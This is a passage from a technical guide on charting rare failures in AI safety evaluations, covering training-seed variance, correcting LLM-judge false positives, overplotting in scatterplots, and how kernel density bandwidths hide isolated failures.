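Runs also form groups when they come from the same trained model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the training seed affects harmfulness. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose data sets without safety-related questions, using five training seeds for each combination. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and scored its harmfulness as the share it fulfilled, according to a judge model.

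Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same training data, one seed led to a score of 0.73 and another to 0.82. The researchers sampled these responses at temperature 0.7, so the gap reflects both training and sampling. If five models were equally harmful, sampling noise alone would separate their highest and lowest scores by an average of at most about 0.05. The training seed probably accounts for some of the rest, but this gap was the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so its size is partly luck. The researchers separated the two sources by testing the same models at temperature 0, where differences came from the training seed, and by running a single fine-tuned model five times at 0.7, where differences came from sampling.

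In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on three mathematics tests with 20 seeds each, varying only the sampling seed. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy. The variation was greatest on tests of 30 and 40 questions, where one answer moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The upper figure may be the full spread between seeds rather than a standard deviation, which can't exceed 9.1 points on 30 independent questions. Their advice to average at least ten runs on such small tests doesn't depend on that figure. Scores on larger tests vary less, but they still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

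If a company deploys a model trained with a bad seed, all its users face that model's failure rate, whereas a bad sampling seed normally affects only one request. Evaluators can therefore pool results across sampling seeds when they estimate a failure rate, but should keep results from different training seeds separate.

### Drawing one bad seed in five

Suppose the example's 1,000 runs came from five fine-tuned models, identical except for the training seed, with 200 runs each, and one model produced all six failures. Its observed failure rate is 3%, the other four have rates of zero, and the average is 0.6%. If all five models had the same underlying failure rate, six failures would all come from one model only about three times in 10,000.

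A chart with one dot per seed shows four dots at zero and one at 3%, so a reader sees immediately that one model differs from the rest. The designer has to place the four dots at zero side by side, or they will overlap and look like one. Each dot also needs its own interval because it rests on only 200 runs, and a model with no failures in those runs could have a true failure rate of up to 1.8%.

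Fraser and colleagues drew the average with a band from the minimum to the maximum. In the example, the band would run from 0% to 3%. It includes the bad model, but it would be the same if the five rates were 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 3%. The average would be higher in that case, at 1.3% instead of 0.6%, but few readers will work out from it how many models are bad. These bands also tend to widen as evaluators add seeds, so a band from 20 seeds isn't comparable with one from five. When the horizontal axis shows training time, thin lines joining each model's dots can show whether the same model is worst throughout, which a band can't.

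An average with a band of one standard deviation is the worst choice here. The standard deviation of the five rates is 1.34 points, so the band runs from −0.7% to 1.9%. It includes negative rates, which are impossible, and leaves out the only model that failed. If a designer cuts the band off at zero, readers lose the obvious sign that something is wrong.

Five seeds may also be too few. If one training seed in five produces a bad model, a set of five will contain no bad model 33% of the time. It takes 14 seeds to bring that below 5%. Training that many large models is usually unaffordable, but a caption that gives the number of training seeds at least lets readers judge how much the chart could have missed.

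### Failures that the judge invents

Suppose the judge now makes mistakes, catching 90% of failures and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless runs, which would be good performance for an automated judge. Among 1,000 runs with a true failure rate of 0.6%, it will flag on average 5.4 of the six failures and 9.9 of the 994 harmless runs. About 65% of the roughly 15 flagged runs are therefore harmless. The flagged rate is about 1.5%, two and a half times the true rate, because harmless runs are so numerous that 1% of them outnumbers the failures.

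Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the standard correction, which dates from 1978. In the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives for failure rates, it is

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

The detection rate is the share of failures that the judge catches. In the example, the corrected rate is (1.53% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.6%. Lee and colleagues also work out when an uncorrected rate is too high, which for this judge is whenever the true failure rate is below 9.1%. That range includes every failure rate that counts as rare.

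The correction works only if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates very precisely. If the false-positive rate were really 1.5%, the same 15 flagged runs would imply a failure rate of 0.04%, and if it were 0.5%, they would imply 1.2%. Evaluators estimate these rates from human-labelled runs. With 200 labelled harmless runs, the standard error of the false-positive rate is 0.7 percentage points, larger than the failure rate itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then small. When failures are rare, it is unstable even for a good judge, because the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge, and they recommend dividing the labelling effort unevenly to shorten it. In this example,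 the best split under their variance formula is about 55 labels on harmless runs for each label on a failure.

When runs are grouped by prompt, the interval also has to reflect variation between prompts, as well as the judge's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both grouping and judge error in a study that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers, together with all their pairs, and drew new error rates for the judge each time. GPT-5.4 had a false-positive rate of 3 in 94, or 3.2%. That was workable for their task, but a judge with the same error rates would flag about 37 runs in the example, 32 of them harmless.

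Asking the same judge again does little to correct its mistakes because it tends to repeat them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared a binomial model of repeated judgements with a beta-binomial one. On one benchmark, the binomial model's intervals were about twelve times narrower, and it underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 settings tested.

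### Marking what a person has checked

When failures are rare, having a person read all 15 flagged runs is simpler than applying the correction. The reader will typically confirm five and clear ten, which removes the false positives without any estimate of how often the judge produces them.

A chart can record the result with three marks: a filled mark for a failure that a person has confirmed, a hollow mark for a flagged run that nobody has read yet, and a small cross for a flagged run that turned out to be harmless. Shape and fill remain distinct in black-and-white print, but colours may not. In a grid of prompts by runs, cells can be filled, outlined or crossed in the same way. The caption should give the counts, such as "15 flagged, 15 read, 5 confirmed", and only confirmed failures should enter a rate labelled as verified. With counts like these, a chart that used filled marks for every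 flagged run before the reading was complete would show about three times as many failures as there are.

Checking the flagged runs doesn't find failures that the judge missed. In the example the judge misses 0.6 of a failure on average, and a person who read 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs would have only about a 6% chance of finding a missed failure. Running the judge on known failures is a more practical way to measure its detection rate, although known failures may be easier to recognise than new ones. The problem is severe with a weak judge, such as one that caught only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents that handle transactions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied that judge and concluded that a flagged rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate unless people have labelled some outputs independently.

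A judge's false positives can also cluster. If it misclassifies the subject of one prompt, such as a question about medication doses, it may repeatedly flag harmless answers to that prompt. This would produce a row of dark cells much like the one for the prompt with a 12% failure rate, and an engineer who had not read the outputs could spend days looking for a fault in the system instead of the judge.

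## Scatterplots of individual runs

A scatterplot shows both scores for every run, whereas a grid of prompts by runs shows only a verdict. Here, each dot is one run, with quality on the horizontal axis and harmfulness on the vertical axis. The 994 ordinary runs form an oval cloud at the lower right, and the six failures lie in a loose row along the top. Readers can see the size of the gap between the two groups and how much the failures differ in quality.

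The scatterplot is much worse at showing how many runs the cloud contains. Dots in the cloud land on top of one another (overplotting), and where it is dense, another run adds no visible mark. A thousand runs are enough to cause this. HoloViews' *Working with large data using datashader*, a tutorial for a Python plotting library, draws 1,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution and notes that later points already hide earlier ones. The failures have empty space around them, so each one is fully visible and catches the eye. The plot therefore makes the ordinary runs look fewer than they are, and makes six failures in a thousand look more important than their number warrants.

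### The failures' share of the ink

Suppose the ordinary dots merge into a blob with the area of 100 separate dots, and the failures cover the area of six. The failures then make up 6/106, or about 6%, of the inked area, although they are only 0.6% of the runs.

The size of this distortion depends on how large the dots are relative to the chart. If the ordinary scores follow bell curves, opaque dots on a chart 400 pixels square, with both axes from 0 to 100, give roughly these results:

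| Diameter of a dot | Area of the blob, in dots | Failures' share of the ink |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 830 | 0.7% |
| 6 pixels | 360 | 1.6% |
| 10 pixels | 180 | 3.2% |
| 15 pixels | 100 | 5.7% |

A 15-pixel dot is large for a chart of this size, but 6-pixel dots overlap just as much on a chart 160 pixels wide. A report that compares a dozen systems side by side may well use charts that small.

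Collecting more runs makes the distortion worse, because the dots for new ordinary runs mostly overlap existing dots, while those for new failures mostly fall on white space. With 10,000 runs, 60 failures and 6-pixel dots, the failures' share of the ink would rise from 1.6% to about 8%, even though the observed failure rate would still be 0.6%.

Micallef, Palmas and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Perceptual Optimization of the Visual Design of Scatterplots*, measure overlap with a closely related formula:

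overlap = 1 − (area covered by ink) / (number of dots × area of one dot).

It is 0 when no dots touch. In the example it is about 63% with 6-pixel dots and 89% with 15-pixel dots. *Dynamic Opacity Optimization for Scatter Plots* (Matejka, Anderson and Fitzmaurice, 2015) gives a simpler measure, the combined area of all the dots divided by the area of the chart. With 6-pixel dots this is only 0.18, which suggests plenty of room. But the simpler measure doesn't depend on where the dots are, and in an AI evaluation with consistent behaviour nearly all of them are in the same place.

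The share of ink is a reason to expect readers to overestimate the failure rate, though it doesn't measure what they believe. *Evaluation of Sampling Methods for Scatterplots* (Yuan, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence that area matters to readers. It asked 100 people which of two marked regions of a chart was denser, and 60% of them reported afterwards that the area the points covered had affected their judgements. Readers can count six isolated dots but not the runs in the blob, so the error is more likely to come from the denominator. A reader who takes the blob for about a hundred runs will estimate a failure rate of about 6%, while one who reads "1,000 runs" in the caption has a good chance of getting the rate right.

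### Transparency

Matejka and colleagues list the usual remedies for overplotting: smaller dots, unfilled dots, different shapes, jitter, transparency and plotting less data. They favour transparency, because it leaves the data unchanged and still works when dots are already tiny. If each dot has opacity *a*, a spot where *k* dots overlap has opacity

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

At 20% opacity, a single dot is pale grey. When dots are 6 pixels wide, about seven overlap at the centre of the example's cloud, and their combined opacity is 79%. The cloud now has a dark middle and light edges, which shows where runs concentrate. If ink is weighted by its opacity, the failures' share of the ink falls from 1.6% to 0.8%. This share would approach the correct 0.6% as the opacity approached zero, but the failures would then be invisible.

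*Handling overlapping points*, a chapter in Claus Wilke's textbook on data visualisation, shows the same conflict in real data. It plots the delays of more than 100,000 flights from Newark airport with fairly transparent dots. Most flights still merge into a black band between 0 and 300 minutes, while flights more than 400 minutes late are barely visible. No single opacity setting solves both problems, because raising it would thicken the band and lowering it would hide the longest delays.

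People who choose the opacity by eye are unlikely to choose it with rare points in mind. Matejka and colleagues' first experiment asked 31 people to adjust the opacity of charts with between 1 and 19,683 points until the light and dark areas were most legible overall. Unless there was very little overplotting, people chose settings that gave a mean opacity of about 40% across the pixels that had any ink, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the example, that would mean setting each dot to about 20%, or somewhat higher because its overplotting is mild. The experiment recorded preferences and did not test whether people could find an isolated point.

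Low opacity does help readers see structure among the ordinary runs. *Modeling the Influence of Visual Density on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots* (Quadri and Rosen, 2020) presents a model of how many clusters people see, based on experiments in which people counted them. In one demonstration, the model predicts that three clusters are clearest at 5% and 10% opacity and invisible at 50% and above. If an AI system sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, its harmless runs might form two clusters, which would look like one if the dots were opaque.

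An opacity that suits one sample size can also mislead at another. *Plotting Pitfalls*, a guide for Datashader, a tool for drawing large data sets, plots two groups of 300 points at 10% opacity and then doubles the number of points. The opacity had worked reasonably well, but with more points the plot becomes misleading. If an evaluator used the same opacity for one system with 1,000 runs and another with 5,000, the second cloud would look darker and more concentrated merely because it had more runs.

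One compromise is to make only the ordinary runs transparent. Drawing the ordinary dots at 20% opacity and the failures at full opacity makes the failures easy to find, but it also raises their share of the ink to about 4%, higher than when every dot was opaque.

### Smaller dots or a larger chart

Shrinking the dots to 2 pixels also brings the share of ink close to the true proportion, but again makes the failures harder to find. Micallef and colleagues tested how well 119 people found outliers, points far from the main distribution, in real data sets. People had the highest success rates with the default styles of the statistical packages MATLAB and R, which used opaque 6-pixel dots, and the lowest with opaque 2-pixel dots in a style taken from an earlier study. The researchers' own automatically optimised designs had success rates between these two and were the fastest to read.

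The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dot size, because the charts also differed in width. The chart with 2-pixel dots was 300 pixels wide, compared with 480 for R and 1,120 for MATLAB. All three preset styles were opaque, so the experiment can't confirm the widely repeated warning that low opacity hides outliers, though it is very plausible.

The widths suggest that enlarging the chart would work better than shrinking the dots. Relative to its chart, a MATLAB dot was slightly smaller than a dot in the worst-performing style, yet people found outliers as well with MATLAB's dots as with R's. Overlap depends on relative size, but the ease of finding a dot may depend more on its absolute size. With 6-pixel dots on a chart 1,200 pixels square, the failures would make up 0.7% of the ink, the same share as with 2-pixel dots on a chart 400 pixels square.

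There is some evidence against large charts. *PixelatedScatter* (2025), which tested several ways of condensing large scatterplots, found that people became worse at spotting outliers as the canvas grew, because each region then contained more coloured pixels. This effect should be weaker for failures surrounded by white space, but perhaps not for those close to the main cloud of points.

### Jitter and rounded scores

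Many judges give whole numbers or favour multiples of five, so different runs can have the same scores. If the judge in the example scored both quality and harmfulness in steps of five, the 994 ordinary runs would occupy only about 54 positions. With 6-pixel dots on the 400-pixel chart, dots at different positions wouldn't touch, so the chart would look like a regular grid with no overplotting. The failures would take up about 10% of the ink, and a reader who counted every visible dot would also wrongly put the failure rate at about 10%.

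Jitter moves each dot by a small random amount so that runs with identical scores separate. This fixes overlap caused by rounding, but it does little for the original example, where the scores already differ and the dots are just crowded. Jitter also changes the plotted values, and *Handling overlapping points* warns that too much of it puts points in places that don't represent the data. In an AI evaluation, this matters most near the failure threshold. A run that scored exactly 80 could be plotted at 78 and look harmless, while one that scored 75 could move up towards the line. Jittering only the quality scores avoids this, since no verdict depends on them.

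A more elaborate alternative arranges the dots so that they never overlap. In the user study for *Gatherplot* (2023), people answered questions more accurately and slightly faster with such a layout than with jitter. The data set was only moderately large, and the paper acknowledges that the method doesn't scale to very large ones. One of the method's modes enlarges outliers to fill the available space, which makes failures easier to spot, but their area then doesn't show how often they occur.

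### Plotting only some of the runs

Plotting a random tenth of the runs would leave about 100 dots with little overlap. The failure rate across such subsets is correct on average, but a reader sees only one subset, and it would omit all six failures about 53% of the time (0.9^6), since each has a 90% chance of being left out. When the subset does include a failure, it usually includes just one, so the chart shows a failure rate of 1%.

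Other methods select points less evenly. Yuan and colleagues compared seven of them on eight data sets with thousands to tens of thousands of points, keeping between 3.6% and 33% of the points in each:

- **Random sampling** gives every point the same chance.
- **Blue noise sampling** spaces the chosen points evenly, and **multi-class blue noise sampling** does this within each labelled class as well as overall.
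- **Density biased sampling** takes more from sparse regions and less from dense ones, and **outlier biased density based sampling** also favours points with high outlier scores.
- **Recursive subdivision based sampling** repeatedly splits the chart and chooses a class to represent each part, aiming to keep both relative densities and outliers.
- **Multi-view Z-order sampling** lines the points up along a curve that winds through the chart, then picks a set that represents the stretches of it.

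The 100 participants were computer science students and researchers, including 16 who worked on visualisation or graphics. They chose the denser of two regions and the denser of two classes within a region, marked outliers, and ranked the thinned charts by how closely their overall shape matched the original.

Random sampling was best for comparing regions, with 98.6% of answers correct. All the methods exceeded 94%, but outlier biased density based sampling and multi-class blue noise sampling were significantly worse than random. Accuracy on class density ranged from 89.8% to 93.8%, with no significant differences between methods. The methods differed far more on outliers. The share of outliers that survived thinning and that participants then marked, adjusted for the most that any method preserved, ranged from 23% to 49%. Recursive subdivision did best, followed by outlier biased density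 based sampling and blue noise. Blue noise scored highest on shape, averaging 6.37 points out of 7, compared with 4.82 for the runner-up.

Outlier biased density based sampling therefore kept outliers but preserved relative density measurably less well. Blue noise and recursive subdivision had no significant loss of accuracy in the region task, but participants only had to say which region was denser. They could answer correctly even if a method shrank a hundredfold difference in density to a twofold one, and a failure rate depends on the size of that difference. *PixelatedScatter* repeated the class-density task with other methods and found that one designed to favour outliers was more likely to make the rarer class look denser on small canvases. When failures are the rarer class, this is the mistake evaluators should worry about most.

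A plot thinned to preserve outliers no longer shows frequencies, because runs in different places had different chances of being kept. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs and plots all six failures but only a random 94 of the 994 ordinary runs. Six of the 100 dots are then failures, which suggests a failure rate of 6% when the true rate is 0.6%. Each ordinary dot stands for about 10.6 runs and each failure dot for one. A reader who has these numbers can recover the true rate, but they can't be worked out from the dots alone.

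The caption must therefore state the original number of runs and failures, how many of each the chart includes, and how the evaluator chose them. For this chart it could read: "The chart shows all 6 failures and a random sample of 94 of the 994 ordinary runs. The observed failure rate was 6 in 1,000 (0.6%; 95% interval 0.22% to 1.30%)." Selecting runs by the harm threshold is simpler and safer than using an automatic outlier method, which makes the caption harder to write because the chance of selection varies across the chart. Outlier methods also select runs for unusual positions rather than harm, so they may keep an unusual but harmless run and drop a failure that has several others nearby.

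### Drawing order and colour

Nothing covers the failures in the example, so the order in which the software draws the dots makes no difference. It would matter if the vertical axis showed answer length and the failures were of ordinary length. The failures with quality scores of 62 and 76 could then lie inside the cloud, where later dots might cover them completely. *Handling overlapping points* shows a real case in a chart of car models, where yellow dots entirely hide the only two four-wheel-drive cars with 2.0-litre engines. Order can mislead even when the groups are equal. Datashader plots 300 red and 300 blue points, and the colour that seems more common depends on which the software draws first.

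Yuan and colleagues drew their points in random order so that no class would systematically cover another. Random order treats large groups fairly but does little to keep a single failure visible. In the densest part of the example's cloud, a 6-pixel point marking a failure would on average show only about a seventh of its area. An evaluator who wants readers to find every failure should draw the failures last.

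Failures inside a cloud need a different colour so that readers can identify them, but the colour makes them more prominent than their frequency warrants. Of the people who commented on the class-density task in Yuan and colleagues' study, 56% said that a bright colour leads to overestimates of density. These are self-reports, and in an earlier test with 160 people, colouring the classes did not significantly affect how accurately they compared whole regions.

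Emphasising some points may also distort a reader's idea of typical behaviour. In *The Weighted Average Illusion*, Hong, Witt and Szafir (2021) asked 130 people to click on the average position of 30 points that varied in size or lightness. People clicked too close to the larger or darker points, even after practice rounds that showed them the right answer. By analogy, six failures drawn as dark points above a pale cloud could make the system's usual output look more harmful than it is. The study measured perceived position rather than frequency, so experiments in which one visible mark sways a judgement are more relevant to how readers perceive failure rates.

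A good scatterplot of the example would colour the failures, draw them on top of the other dots at the same size, and print "6 of 1,000 runs" beside them. The other dots could be partly transparent, or a density plot could replace them, with only the failures shown as dots. The printed count matters most when the chart compares systems, because two clouds of dots can look the same size even if one contains ten times as many runs.

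## Density estimates

A density estimate avoids overplotting by replacing the dots with a smooth curve or surface that is higher where runs are more frequent. Two runs with identical scores raise it twice as far as one run does. In the example, the failures correctly account for 0.6% of the area or volume under the estimate, but this share is spread so thinly that readers may not see it.

### One bump for each run

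The usual version is the kernel density estimate, which dates from papers by Rosenblatt in 1956 and Parzen in 1962. The software places a small bump, called a kernel, on each run's score and adds all the bumps together. For a single score such as harmfulness, the estimate at *x* is

f(*x*) = 1/(*nh*) × Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*),

where *n* is the number of runs, *x*ᵢ is the score of run *i*, *K* is the shape of the bump and *h* is the bandwidth. The sum covers all the runs. Most software uses a bell curve, *K*(*u*) = exp(−*u*²/2)/√(2π), and the bandwidth is then the bump's standard deviation. Dividing by *nh* gives each bump an area of 1/*n*, so the total area is 1.

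With two scores, each bump is a small hill with its own bandwidth in each direction:

f(*x*, *y*) = 1/(*n* *h*₁ *h*₂) × Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*₁) × *K*((*y* − *y*ᵢ)/*h*₂).

A chart can show the height of the resulting surface in perspective, as colour, or with contour lines that join points of equal density.

### Default bandwidths

A very narrow bandwidth produces a jagged curve with spikes at individual runs, and a very wide one blurs separate groups together. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests via Kernel Density Estimation* (2026) concludes that no method of choosing the bandwidth is best for all data. Many people use their software's default.

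The statistical language R uses Silverman's rule of thumb for a single score. As Ripley, in *Bandwidth Selectors for Kernel Density Estimation*, describes it, the rule is

*h* = 0.9 × min(standard deviation, interquartile range/1.34) × *n*^(−1/5).

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores. Dividing it by 1.34 gives roughly the standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. *Bandwidth selection*, part of an online textbook, explains that the interquartile range limits the influence of outliers. In the example, the six failures raise the standard deviation of the harmfulness scores to 7.7, but the interquartile range divided by 1.34 is only about 5. The rule uses the smaller number and gives a bandwidth of about 1.1. A common variant replaces the multiplier 0.9 with 1.06. R also offers the Sheather-Jones method, which estimates how sharply the density curves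 and then chooses a bandwidth based on that estimate.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a simpler default, Scott's rule. It multiplies the spread of the data by *n*^(−1/(*d* + 4)), where *n* is the number of runs and *d* is the number of scores per run. For 1,000 runs with two scores, the factor is 0.316. Multiplying the standard deviations of the ordinary runs, 8 for quality and 5 for harmfulness, by this factor gives bandwidths of about 2.5 and 1.6. According to SciPy's documentation, the estimate works best for data with one peak and tends to smooth too much when there are several, as in this example, which has one large peak and six very small ones.

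### How high a single failure rises

With these bandwidths, the height of a failure's bump is easy to calculate. An isolated run has a bump of height 1/(2π*n* × 2.5 × 1.6). The 994 ordinary bumps add up to a large hill. Smoothing adds the variance of the kernel to the variance of the data, so the hill has standard deviations of √(8² + 2.5²) = 8.4 for quality and √(5² + 1.6²) = 5.2 for harmfulness. The failure's height relative to the main peak is therefore

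(8.4 × 5.2) / (994 × 2.5 × 1.6) ≈ 1.1%.

If a side view shows the surface 400 pixels high, the failure is a bump about 4 pixels high. If colour shows height on a 256-step scale, the failure's centre is fewer than three steps from the background.

Doubling both bandwidths spreads each bump over four times the area, so its height falls to a quarter. The main peak falls by only about a fifth, because most of its width comes from real differences between runs. The failure's bump is then about 0.35% as high as the main peak, or 1.4 pixels, and its colour differs from the background by less than one step.

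The default can cause some of this flattening by itself. SciPy calculates the spread from the whole sample, including the six failures, which raise the standard deviation of harmfulness from 5 to 7.7. The bandwidths become about 2.6 and 2.4, which lowers each failure's bump by a third, to about 0.75% of the peak. An evaluator can prevent this by calculating the bandwidths from the ordinary runs alone or from interquartile ranges.

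Collecting more runs doesn't help either. With 10,000 runs, Scott's rule would reduce the bandwidths to about 1.7 and 1.1, but each run would contribute a tenth as much volume. An isolated failure's bump would be only 0.23% as high as the peak. About 60 runs would fail, and some of their bumps would overlap, but most would still be very low. In a scatterplot, extra runs do make the failures more prominent.

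A density curve of harmfulness alone shows the six failures no better, even though they all score between 82 and 98. If their scores are evenly spaced, their part of the curve is about half a percent as high as the main peak, or about two pixels in a chart 400 pixels high. This holds for any bandwidth between 1 and 5, because narrower bumps are taller but overlap less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

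### Scores near the ends of the scale

The kernel formula allows scores of any size, but the judge's scale stops at 0 and 100. A failure with a harmfulness of 98 has about 11% of its bump above 100 when the bandwidth is 1.6, and about 27% when the bandwidth is 3.2. If the software cuts the curve off at 100, the chart omits that probability.

The leak matters more when many runs score at or near the end of the scale. A very safe system might have most of its harmfulness scores close to 0, with the true density highest at 0. About half of each bump at the boundary falls below zero, so the curve reaches only about half its proper height there. Because the main peak is too low, any failures at the other end look relatively more common.

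A common remedy is reflection, which folds the part of each bump that falls outside the scale back inside. *A Fast, Closed-Form Bandwidth Selector for the Beta Kernel Density Estimator* (2026) favours beta kernels, which change shape along the scale and never extend past its ends. They are also narrower near the ends, which suits data clustered there. This is awkward for showing rare failures, because a single run at 98 gets a taller bump than a single run at 82.

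Bumps can also extend across the failure threshold. With a bandwidth of 1.6, a harmless run at 79 has about 27% of its probability above 80. The example has no runs that close to the threshold, but real evaluations often do, so evaluators should calculate the failure rate by counting runs rather than measuring the area under the curve.

### Scores that take few values

A smooth curve implies that scores between the observed ones are possible. If the judge in the example used only multiples of five, about 38% of the ordinary runs would have a harmfulness score of 15. With R's default bandwidth, about 1.7, the curve would be about half its peak height at 17.5, a score that no run could have.

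*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) suggests considering whether scores are really discrete if any single value accounts for more than 2% of the sample. The paper is about checking statistical models against data, but its tests of whether a density curve represents a sample apply equally to scores from AI runs.

To detect poor fit in general, they recommend calculating, for each run, the share of the area under the density curve to the left of its score. If the curve fits, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software plots their cumulative distribution with a band that should contain it 95% of the time when the fit is good. If the plotted line leaves the band, the density curve has probability in the wrong place, and the position of the departure shows where.

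Säilynoja and colleagues tested density estimates on samples whose true distributions they knew. An ordinary estimate failed on a distribution with sharp limits, but one that detected the limits automatically and used reflection passed. When the density had sudden steps, an estimate using Silverman's rule to set the bandwidth failed, while one using the narrower Sheather-Jones bandwidth passed. Even the Sheather-Jones estimate failed when they replaced a fifth of the values in a bell-shaped sample with exactly 1. They recommend density curves mainly for data known to be smooth, and otherwise prefer a plot of stacked dots, each representing an equal share of the sample.

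A curve can pass this test and still make the failures hard to see. In the example, 0.6% of the runs have a harmfulness above 80, and so does almost exactly 0.6% of the area under the curve, but the curve is only two pixels high there.

### Groups scaled to the same height

Some charts draw a density curve for each group and scale the curves to the same height so that their shapes are easy to compare. If an evaluator did this here, the curve for the six failures would be as tall as the curve for the 994 ordinary runs. Giving both curves an area of 1, which many plotting tools do by default, has nearly the same effect, because the two groups have similar spreads in harmfulness. To show how common each group is, the evaluator has to multiply each area-1 curve by its group's share of the runs and plot both on the same vertical scale.

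Scaling can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose a second system has the same six failures, but its ordinary runs vary twice as much in both quality and harmfulness. With the same bandwidths, its main peak is much lower. If both plots are scaled to the same peak height, the bumps for its failures are 4.1% as high as the peak, compared with 1.1% for the first system, and a reader could easily conclude that the second system fails almost four times as often.

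*Looks Good To Me* (Correll, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem in histograms. Software often scales a histogram to its tallest bar, so when extra data fall into that bar, its height on the page stays the same and all the others shrink.

### An experiment in which smoothing helped

Correll and colleagues tested whether smoothing hides outliers from readers, as the calculations so far suggest, and found the opposite. They recruited 32 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and excluded two who got every training question wrong, leaving 30. Each trial showed 20 small charts of the same type. Nineteen contained 50 random values from a bell curve, and the other had a flaw that the participant had to find. A random guess would be right 5% of the time.

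The three kinds of flaw were a gap where values were missing, a spike of identical values, and a group of outliers at one end. Each affected 10, 15 or 20 of the 50 points. The charts were histograms, density plots or one-dimensional dot plots, each with three settings, so the analysis included 81 trials per participant.

| | Correct answers, all flaws | Correct answers, outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Density plot | 56.8% | 64.3% |
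| Dot plot | 48.3% | 41.7% |
| Histogram | 40.9% | 39.8% |

Density plots were significantly better than the other two charts for finding outliers. The bandwidths were 0.0175, 0.035 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Silverman's rule gave the widest. The researchers had expected narrower bandwidths to make every flaw easier to find. This was true for spikes, but wider bandwidths worked better for outliers. They explain that the outliers were too far from the main group to blend into it, so a wider kernel turned them into a broader, more noticeable hump. It also smoothed out the few extreme values that occur by chance in any sample, which might otherwise have looked like flaws.

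The explanation depends on the outliers being numerous and close together. Even ten outliers made up a fifth of the data, and they all fell in a narrow interval at one end of the scale. By a rough calculation, Silverman's bandwidth would give them a hump more than half as high as the main one, and with 20 outliers their hump would be the taller one. The failures in the example form bumps about 1% as high as the main peak. They are also mostly far apart in quality, so doubling the bandwidths lowers their bumps without merging them.

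Finding 20 outliers was not significantly easier than finding 10, but that is little evidence of how easy it would be to find six in 1,000. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a sample of 50 usually contains no failures. Correll and colleagues themselves caution that one outlier in a million points might not be visible.

Participants also had help that a reader of an evaluation wouldn't have. They knew that one chart was flawed, knew what kind of flaw to look for, and could compare it with 19 normal charts. Someone looking at a single density plot of an AI system's results has no such comparison and may not suspect that anything is missing.

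The dot plots were also at a disadvantage because their dots were 20 pixels wide in charts 150 pixels wide, and never more than 35% opaque. The outliers typically occupied a strip narrower than one dot, so they merged into a single blob that participants couldn't count. A scatterplot showing six failures as separate, opaque dots would look very different. The experiment shows that smoothing can reveal a large cluster of unusual runs, such as a second mode of behaviour, but not that a density plot is better than dots for isolated failures.

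### Ordinary settings that hide a flaw

The same paper shows how badly a chart can represent its data without looking suspicious. The researchers wrote a program that adds a flaw to a data set and then tries plausible chart settings: from 3 to 50 histogram bins, bandwidths from 0.1 to 0.25, and dots of various sizes and opacities. It keeps the settings that minimise the average difference in pixel colour between the charts with and without the flaw. In one case, they added ten identical values to 50 values from a bell curve. With the settings the program chose, the resulting spike almost disappeared from all three types of chart.

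The researchers acknowledge that the difference between pixels is an imperfect measure of what people notice, and even the narrowest bandwidth in the search was about 40% wider than Silverman's rule would give. But the experiment with readers also found that defaults had large effects. Participants found gaps only 7% of the time with the seven histogram bins that a standard rule recommends, barely better than guessing, compared with 36% with 14 bins. When ten of the 50 values were identical, participants answered correctly 35% of the time with a heavily smoothed density plot and 85% of the time with pale dots.

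An evaluator can run a similar check on any density plot by drawing it with and without the failures. If the two versions look the same, readers can't tell from the plot whether the system ever fails. In the example, the default bandwidths already produce this result.

### Logarithmic and square-root scales

If the density of failures is too low to see, an evaluator can change how height or colour represents it. A square-root scale enlarges small values, and a logarithmic scale enlarges them further. Säilynoja and colleagues discuss the square-root scale as a way to make rare values visible in charts of counts. They recommend printing the original frequencies on the axis, with tick marks or horizontal lines to show that the spacing is uneven.

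For the bump that is 1.1% as high as the main peak, the choice of scale makes a large difference:

| Scale | Height of the failure in a 400-pixel chart | Times higher the main peak looks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 pixels | 90 |
| Square root | 42 pixels | 9.5 |
| Logarithmic, starting at 0.1% of the peak | 139 pixels | 2.9 |
| Logarithmic, starting at 0.01% of the peak | 204 pixels | 2.0 |

The failure is easy to see on all three non-linear scales, but its height no longer shows how rare it is. A logarithmic scale also can't include zero, so the designer has to choose where it starts. With the same data, moving the start from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the failure by 65 pixels.

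The same happens with colour. If a logarithmic colour scale starts at 0.01% of the peak, each failure becomes a coloured patch about 15 points wide in quality and 10 points high in harmfulness. The six patches cover between a fifth and a quarter of the coloured area. Readers who judge frequency by area would overestimate the failure rate even more than with the large dots of a crowded scatterplot. Each patch also looks like a region where several runs occurred, although its width comes entirely from the kernel.

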